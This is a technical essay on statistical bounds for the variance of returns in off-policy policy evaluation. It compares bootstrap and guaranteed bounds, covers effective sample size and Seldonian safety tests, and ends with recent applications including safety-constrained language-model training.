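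People usually defend the bootstrap by pointing out that a guaranteed interval may be useless. For the two-valued distribution, the guaranteed interval had an average length of 0.25 even with 60 observations, so it was vacuous. Chandak and colleagues argue that bootstrap intervals can be more informative in practice because they are much tighter. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes a similar choice for means between Hoeffding's inequality, which is exact but often conservative, and the bootstrap, which needs asymptotic assumptions that are "often mild". Its main results use Hoeffding's inequality.

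This reply is reasonable when the importance ratios are moderate and the record is large, but it is much weaker for long episodes. Their weighted returns are mostly near zero with a few large values, which is closer to the two-valued distribution than the uniform one. The bootstrap interval is then often narrow because the record is missing some of the large values.

### The 2021 variance experiments

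Chandak and colleagues tested the two-moment bounds and the bootstrap on three simulated problems, with 100 trials and δ = 0.05 for each bound. In each trial they collected new episodes from β, computed the bounds and checked them against the true variance.

| Problem | What the policy chooses | How β relates to π |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | One item to show a customer | Equal mixture of π and uniformly random choice |
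| 4×4 gridworld | One of eight directions at each step, with random transitions | Constructed in a similar way |
| Type 1 diabetes | Two parameters of an insulin-dosing formula | Normal distribution centred halfway between π's mean and a random policy's mean |

Chandak and colleagues trained near-optimal evaluation policies with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The double-sampling estimate converged to the true variance in all three problems. The sample variance of the weighted returns, which estimates the wrong quantity, was too far from the true variance to appear on the plots. The plug-in estimate was nearly unbiased in the recommender and gridworld problems but visibly biased in the diabetes problem when the sample was small.

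The bootstrap gave tighter intervals than the two-moment bounds, which were conservative. Chandak and colleagues warn that the bootstrap can fail with probability greater than δ.

These were easy problems for importance sampling. In the recommender, β follows π half the time, so no importance ratio can exceed 2. The diabetes ratios have no such cap because the two normal distributions have different centres. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the mean squared ratio is about 55, compared with 1.64 in the two-action example.

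More importantly, both problems in effect have one step. The diabetes simulator advances minute by minute through a whole day, but the policy only sets the dosing parameters, so each episode contributes a single ratio. Only the gridworld multiplies ratios over several steps, and each factor there is at most 2, so ten steps would give a maximum ratio of 1,024, compared with 10¹⁰ in the ten-step example. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long episodes or policies that differ greatly.

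### How much a simulation can reveal

In a simulator, researchers can run π enough times to estimate the true variance as accurately as they need, then count how often a bound misses it. With real records, they can't do this until someone deploys π.

A small number of trials gives an imprecise estimate of a bound's failure rate. If a bound fails in 5 of 100 trials, its true failure rate could be from about 2% to 11%. A researcher would need about 3,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that a bound fails 6% of the time instead of 5%. With 30 trials, a bound that fails 10% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at most twice, which would look acceptable at δ = 0.05.

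Even unlimited trials would measure coverage only for the distributions in the experiment. Guaranteed coverage must hold for every distribution that meets the assumptions, so only a proof can establish it. A simulation can refute the guarantee, but only if it includes a case where the method fails. For example, the published lower bound on the second moment is invalid when the coupled sum can be negative. Simulations of the recommender cannot reveal this error, because with a single step the coupled sum is ρG², which is never negative.

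Simulations also tend to satisfy the assumptions by construction. The researcher knows β's action probabilities exactly, the episodes are independent and the environment stays the same. A measured failure rate of 2% in a diabetes simulator would not include the risk that a hospital's records violate one of these conditions.

### The band against the two-moment bound

In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues compared the two-moment bound with bounds from a confidence band. They again used a recommender, a diabetes simulator and a gridworld. This time the diabetes policy chose from a discrete set of parameters, and the gridworld had continuous, partially observable states. Two behaviour policies supplied the gridworld data, one following π half the time and the other three quarters of the time.

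Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials and bounded the mean, the variance, a quantile and the average of the lowest returns. One band covers all four quantities at δ = 0.05. The two-moment bound and the bootstrap cover one quantity at a time, so each of those bounds used a failure probability of 0.05/4.

For the variance, the main text reports that the band often needed about a tenth as much data as the two-moment bound, while the appendix describes the reduction as "up to" tenfold. The smaller failure probability explains little of this difference, since it increases the number of episodes the two-moment bound needs by only about 30%. The bootstrap intervals were tighter than both but did not have guaranteed coverage.

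Chandak and colleagues say the band has an advantage because the squared mean depends quadratically on ρ, which makes its variance "doubly exponential" in the length of the episode.

The two-action example provides a check, because it has one step and no ratio above 1.8, so nothing can grow with episode length. Even so, the band's variance interval is much narrower than the two-moment interval. To separate the causes, take the intervals for the mean and the second moment from the band itself, and subtract in the usual way:

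| Method | Variance interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on the two moments, then subtraction | [0.015, 0.050] | 0.035 |
| Both moments from the band, then subtraction | [0.024, 0.042] | 0.018 |
| Search of the band | [0.031, 0.035] | 0.004 |

The band's tighter bounds on the moments halve the width. Avoiding the subtraction, and with it the dependency problem, then reduces the width by a further factor of almost five. Most of the advantage in this example is therefore unrelated to powers of ρ.

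The explanation from Chandak and colleagues is partly right. When the interval for the mean is much wider than the mean itself, as can easily happen with long episodes, the square of its half-width accounts for most of the error in the squared mean. But capping the squared mean, as the 2021 paper recommends, limits this error.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two newer experiments measure other quantities but bear on these results. In *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, Bourigault and Bourigault (2026) studied rules for choosing which of five language models should answer a request. They aimed to certify from logged data that at least 95% of requests would stay within a cost budget. Bounding the weighted frequency of requests over budget took about 1,900 logs to succeed 90% of the time, while using the same inequality to bound the weighted frequency of requests within budget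 took about 26,700. When the requirement was 99%, the figures were 8,600 and more than 300,000.

The two frequencies sum to 1 under the new policy, but their weighted estimates have very different scatter. Nearly all requests stay within budget, so the second estimate has the full variation of the importance ratios. For the same reason, a confidence band that averages only ρ · 1{G ≤ ν} will be loose near the highest returns, where the upper variance bound is most sensitive. The tenfold saving that Chandak and colleagues found therefore does not apply to bands in general. Bourigault and Bourigault also tested a betting method that uses the known average of the weights, and it removed the gap.

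Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the bootstrap on episodes with many steps. Their method estimates the environment's transition probabilities and rewards from the record, then generates new episodes from this model instead of resampling whole episodes. It requires finite sets of states and actions. They measured coverage for the mean return, which they estimated without importance ratios. One test problem had ten steps, and the other, cliff-walking, had episodes of random length and a penalty of 50 for falling off a cliff. The table shows coverage and average interval width at a nominal 95%, from 100 trials.

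| Problem | Episodes | Resampling episodes | Model-based bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step | 50 | 91%, width 2.98 | 89%, width 2.13 |
| Ten-step | 1,000 | 95%, width 0.39 | 95%, width 0.39 |
| Cliff-walking | 50 | 93%, width 944 | 72%, width 687 |
| Cliff-walking | 100 | 99%, width 67 | 86%, width 96 |
| Cliff-walking | 1,000 | 94%, width 2.47 | 94%, width 2.50 |

With 1,000 episodes, the two methods perform equally well. With 50 cliff-walking episodes, the model-based intervals had an average width of 687 but missed the true mean more than a quarter of the time. A large average width does not imply good coverage, because a few enormous intervals can raise the average while many others are too narrow. Wang and colleagues also prove that the return variance in the fitted model converges to σ², but only when π generated the data.

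## When a variance bound can settle a policy decision

A variance bound with guaranteed coverage may still be too wide to settle whether to run π. The decision also requires a limit, the largest return variance that the hospital or company will tolerate. The analyst adopts π only if the upper variance bound U is at most this limit, and otherwise keeps the old policy. A policy whose variance σ² exceeds the limit can pass only if U is below σ², which happens with probability at most δ.

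In the two-action example, the two-moment interval with Hoeffding's inequality had an upper end of 0.098. π therefore passes a variance limit of 0.10 but fails a limit of 0.05, even though its true variance of 0.0324 is below both. Popoviciu's upper bound of 0.25 is also valid, but it is too large for any policy to pass either limit.

The figure of 0.098 assumes that the sample averages equal their true values. The bound varies from record to record with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so π would meet the limit of 0.10 in about 70% of records. Lowering the bound to 0.05 by the same method would take about 140,000 episodes. The centred empirical Bernstein bound is 0.034 with a good centre, so it meets the stricter limit of 0.05 with the original 10,000 episodes.

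We can conclude that the returns of π vary too much only if the lower bound on their variance is above the limit. Failing the test is not enough. If the limit lies between the lower and upper bounds, we cannot tell from the data whether the variance exceeds it.

Keeping the old policy can also be the riskier choice. In the example, β earns 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.09. An analyst who rejects π under the limit of 0.05 keeps a policy with nearly three times π's variance. The analyst can compare the two policies because β's own returns need no importance weights. With 10,000 episodes, Maurer and Pontil's lower bound on β's variance is 0.074. The two-moment upper bound for π with the tail switch was 0.050. Each bound has a total failure probability of 0.025, so together they show with 95% confidence that π has the lower variance.

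The limit should be based on the application's requirements and set before anyone sees the bound. U would still be valid if the limit were changed afterwards, but a limit adjusted to fit the result can no longer be used to reject a policy.

The failure probability δ limits how often an unacceptable policy passes, but it doesn't limit the share of accepted policies that are unacceptable. Suppose a company tests 100 policies with δ = 5%, and 90 of them exceed the variance limit. If each of those 90 passes with probability 5% and each of the other ten passes with probability 70%, about 4.5 unacceptable policies and 7 acceptable ones would pass on average, so nearly 40% of the accepted policies would exceed the limit. Conservative bounds fail less often than δ, so the real share would usually be lower.

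### Effective sample size and episode length

Effective sample size measures how much information weighting costs. Suppose an analyst averages n independent values with weights w_i and divides by the sum of the weights. If the values have variance s² and are unrelated to the weights, the average has variance s² · Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An unweighted average of m values has variance s²/m. The two are equal when m is

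n_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

When the weights are importance ratios, E_β[ρ] is 1, so n_eff is about n / E_β[ρ²] in large samples. In the two-action example, E_β[ρ²] is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64, so 10,000 episodes give an n_eff of about 6,100.

Now suppose each episode consists of T independent choices of this kind. The ratio and its square are then products of T independent factors, so E_β[ρ²] = 1.64^T.

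| Steps | Mean squared ratio | Effective episodes out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 840 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 |

The last row means the data contain almost no episodes like those π would typically produce. Over 20 steps, π takes the first action at least 18 times in 68% of episodes, while β does so in only about two episodes in 10,000.

Even 71 episodes generated by π itself would give only a loose upper bound on the variance of its returns. For returns between 0 and 1 with a sample standard deviation of 0.18, Maurer and Pontil's upper bound on the variance would be (0.18 + 0.29)², or about 0.22, barely below Popoviciu's bound of 0.25.

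Effective sample size is only a rough guide because it ignores how the returns relate to the ratios. In the single-step example, the plain weighted average of G is as precise as an average over about 660 episodes from π, while the tail-switched average is as precise as one over 32,000. The formula also overestimates effective sample size when the largest ratios are missing from the data, as they often are.

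Real records can be much worse than the example. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Each episode had only two decisions, yet the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, far below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10%. The largest importance ratio was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee ruled out importance sampling for the main evaluation.

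In language models every token is a step, so small differences between policies compound. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training with samples from an outdated version of a model, calls this the "Curse of the Horizon". If the mean squared importance ratio is 1.01 per token and the tokens are independent, the mean squared ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000, and 10,000 such responses have an effective sample size of about 0.5.

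*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) reduces the problem in training by raising each ratio to a power between 0 and 1, chosen to keep the effective sample size above a target. After normalisation, the tempered ratios are the correct weights for a policy partway between the old and new ones. A variance bound computed from them would apply to that intermediate policy, not to π.

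### How far Markov structure or a model can help

The full product of ratios allows for any effect that early actions might have on later rewards. In a Markov decision process, the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so an analyst can weight each reward by how much more often π would reach that state and take that action than β would, instead of by the ratio for the whole history. Chandak et al. and Huang et al. both mention methods that use this to estimate the mean, and leave the extension to variances and other measures of risk to future work.

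The saving could be very large. With the independent steps above, each reward depends on only one action, so its weight has a mean squared value of 1.64 however long the episode is. The second moment also contains products of rewards from two different steps, which need the ratios for both steps and so have weights with a mean squared value of 1.64², or 2.69. For any one of these products, 10,000 episodes of 20 steps would give an effective sample size of about 3,700 episodes instead of half an episode.

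This is the most favourable case, because actions have no lasting effects and the analyst knows it. Usually the analyst would have to estimate how often each policy visits each state and, for the second moment, each pair of states at different steps. A bound that ignored the errors in these estimates would no longer have guaranteed coverage. The analyst could instead add the reward earned so far to the state, which makes the return a function of the final state alone. But this creates many more states, and each needs its own ratio.

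A model of the environment can remove the variance from β's choice of actions, as in the doubly robust estimate of Huang and colleagues. They prove that, in a restricted class of problems, no unbiased estimate of the return distribution has lower variance than this one does with a perfect model. That variance still includes the randomness of each transition, multiplied by the squared importance ratio of all the steps before it. So even a perfect model solves the problem of long episodes only when transitions are nearly deterministic or have little effect on the return.

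### Whether variance is the right target

People often ask about variance because they worry about bad outcomes. Suppose that a return below 0.3 would be harmful. Cantelli's inequality turns a mean and a variance into a limit on the probability of a low return. For any t > 0,

Pr(G ≤ μ − t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

The limit rises as the variance rises and as the mean falls, so the analyst uses the upper bound on the variance, 0.098, and the lower bound on the mean, 0.713. This gives t = 0.713 − 0.3 = 0.413, so the chance of a return below 0.3 is at most 0.098/(0.098 + 0.171), or about 0.36. The total failure probability is 0.025 because the variance bound relies on the same lower bound for the mean. Allowing a failure probability of 0.05 would reduce the limit only to 0.35.

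It is better to bound the probability itself, as the confidence band does at each key point. The probability is estimated by averaging the weighted indicator ρ · 1{G < 0.3}, which in the example is 0 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, so the average is 0.1. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.12, a third of the limit from Cantelli's inequality, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives 0.104. Dietrich and colleagues bound the failure probability of a control system in the same way.

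More data would not close the gap. Even with the exact mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 0.143, because it must hold even for the worst distribution with those two moments.

Judging a policy by its variance also penalizes it for unusually high returns. Suppose one policy's return is 0.55 in 90% of episodes and 0.05 in the rest, while another's is 0.45 in 90% and 0.95 in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0225, but only the first risks a return far below the mean.

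In medicine, much of the variance may have little to do with the policy. In Rhee's registry, information recorded independently of treatment predicted about 70% of the variation in patients' disability after three months. A limit on the total variance would then mostly restrict how much patients can differ.

Variance is still the right target when it is part of the objective. Chandak and colleagues mention methods that maximise the mean return while penalising the variance. If the objective is μ − σ², the bounds in the example imply that π achieves at least 0.713 − 0.098 = 0.615, compared with 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41 for β. So π is clearly better on this objective, even though its variance bound is higher than β's variance.

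A variance limit also suits a process in which deviations in either direction from the usual result cause trouble. A variance bound also helps in planning a trial. Estimating π's mean return with a standard error of 0.01 takes σ²/0.0001 episodes from π, so a variance bound of 0.098 means that 980 episodes are enough, although the true variance requires only 324.

### Separate data and the option of no solution

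Safe policy improvement accepts or rejects a policy based on its mean return. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the aim as finding a policy that, with high probability, is better than a given baseline or worse by at most a permitted margin.

The Seldonian framework, which Thomas and others introduced in 2019, extends the idea to any measure of unacceptable behaviour. The user defines a function g that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the algorithm must return a policy with g > 0 with probability at most δ. For a variance limit, g(π) is σ² minus the limit. A typical algorithm has four steps:

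1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Choose a candidate policy using only the first part.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on g for this candidate using only the second part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The last outcome counts as safe by definition. The user then usually keeps the old policy, so the guarantee is only as good as that policy.

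The split is essential because a flexible policy can memorise the data. Suppose 10,000 patients each receive one of two treatments at random, and every outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the treatment. An algorithm with detailed patient data could learn to repeat the recorded treatment for every patient who scored 1 and choose the other treatment for every patient who scored 0. The importance ratio is then 2 for each success and 0 for each failure, so ρ(1 − G) is zero for every patient. The tail-switched two-moment method would put the variance below 0.005, but the variance for new patients would still be 0.25, and a test on them would reveal the error.

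Splitting the data loosens the variance bound. If half of the 10,000 episodes in the two-action example are used to choose π, the upper bound rises from 0.098 to 0.124, and π no longer meets the limit of 0.10.

When the data cannot support a large change, an analyst can propose a smaller one. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* describes, departs from the old policy only for state-action pairs that appear often enough in the data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to limit how far the new policy's action probabilities can rise above the safe policy's. They guarantee that the expected loss, averaged over possible data sets, stays below a chosen level. A Seldonian test instead limits the probability that a particular data set leads to an unacceptable policy.

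Introducing the new policy gradually has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst evaluates a policy that follows π in a randomly chosen tenth of episodes and β in the rest. For ten-step episodes with a mean squared ratio of 141, mixing lowers this to 1 + 0.1² × 140, or 2.4. The effective sample size of the 10,000 episodes rises from 71 to about 4,200. The resulting bound applies to the variance of the mixture's returns, which includes a contribution from the difference between the two policies' mean returns.

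### Applications in 2025 and 2026

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a Seldonian test to language models. They train one model to score the helpfulness of responses and another to score their harmfulness. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping an inflated upper estimate of its average harm score below a limit. The inflation makes the candidate model more likely to pass the final test, which uses fresh responses to held-out prompts. The test needs no importance ratios because the candidate model generates these responses.

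With δ = 0.1, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be only about 4%. In another experiment, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the safety test, the method met all five harm limits tested, while an earlier method without a statistical test missed the two strictest. This experiment had only one trial per limit.

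The guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues concerns the average harm score, so a model could pass and still give a few very harmful responses. They use the standard deviation of the scores to calculate the bound on the mean, but they do not bound the variance. Their main test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. They offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative when the scores have known limits.

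In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with logged data. Best-of-N means generating N responses and using the one that a scoring model ranks highest. Calculating importance ratios normally requires the probability of every response, which companies that sell access to a model often do not disclose. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the ratio depends only on a response's rank. If responses rarely repeat, the ratio is N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the original model's responses with a lower score.

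The importance ratio never exceeds N, however long the responses are. Its mean square is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. As a result, 10,000 logged responses have an effective sample size of about 2,300 for N = 8 and 78 for N = 256. In simulations, the 95% interval for the mean reward was 0.052 wide at N = 8 and 0.455 wide at N = 256.

They choose the N with the highest lower bound on its improvement over the original model, and keep the original model if no lower bound is positive. The bounds hold simultaneously for all candidate values of N, which lets them choose N and test the improvement on the same data, although the guarantee is only approximate in finite samples. They bound only the mean, but their estimated ratios are unbiased and never exceed N, so an analyst could apply them to squared rewards to obtain a variance bound with guaranteed coverage. When each answer is either right or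 wrong, as in their mathematics test, the mean determines the variance.

Researchers have used similar rules outside language-model training. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) uses a lower bound on performance to produce a "deploy-or-not certificate" for controlling buses with flexible routes. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses language models to write inventory policies and adopts one only if a lower confidence bound exceeds a threshold. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests the improvement over a baseline on held-out data. All three base their decisions on mean performance, and none of the applications from 2025 and 2026 bounds the variance of returns.

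### What voids the guarantee

Test data can influence the choice of policy in less obvious ways than memorisation. An analyst might design the reward after looking at the full record, or try several inequalities and report the lowest bound. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) states that its lower bound on the mean requires the policy and the test data to be independent. Variance bounds require the same, unless they hold simultaneously for every candidate policy.

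The guarantee also fails when the behaviour probabilities are estimated, so it doesn't hold for most records of doctors' decisions. A trial in which software randomises treatments with known probabilities would avoid the problem.

Software can record the wrong probabilities, too. *PipelineRL* (2025), a system for training language models, notes that the policy generating the text often differs from the one being trained because of outdated weights, reduced numerical precision or differences between programs. If the recorded probability of each token is off by 0.1% in the same direction, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is off by a factor of 2.7.

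A simple check is to average the importance ratios. The average should be close to 1 however different the two policies are. In the two-action example, an analyst who believed that β took the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5 would find an average of 0.875, which is 20 standard errors below 1 with 10,000 episodes. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports average ratios that deviate from 1 in language-model training, and takes this as a sign of sampling bias. But in long episodes the average can also fall below 1 because the record is missing the largest ratios. An average of exactly 1 does not prove that the probabilities are right, since errors can cancel.

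Methods that avoid importance ratios are still vulnerable to unrecorded or misleading causes. Rhee fitted a value function instead, and at first found a statistically significant improvement over doctors' decisions (p = 0.0002). A standard check for unmeasured confounding detected no problem. But the reward partly reflected how ill the patients had been on arrival, and sicker patients received more intensive treatment. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the estimated improvement fell by three quarters and was no longer significant (p = 0.29).

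A bound can also fail if the environment changes. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender system in which customers' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes. Bounds that assumed a stable environment failed to contain the future return distribution when the drift was fast. A method that extrapolated the trend did better, but its bounds were wider and only approximate.

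Deploying a policy can change the environment. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken a guarantee based on earlier prompts. Once π is running, however, its variance can be bounded from its own returns, without importance weights. In the two-action example, Maurer and Pontil's bound would confirm a variance below 0.05 after about 3,150 episodes from π. The two-moment bound required 140,000 episodes from β.
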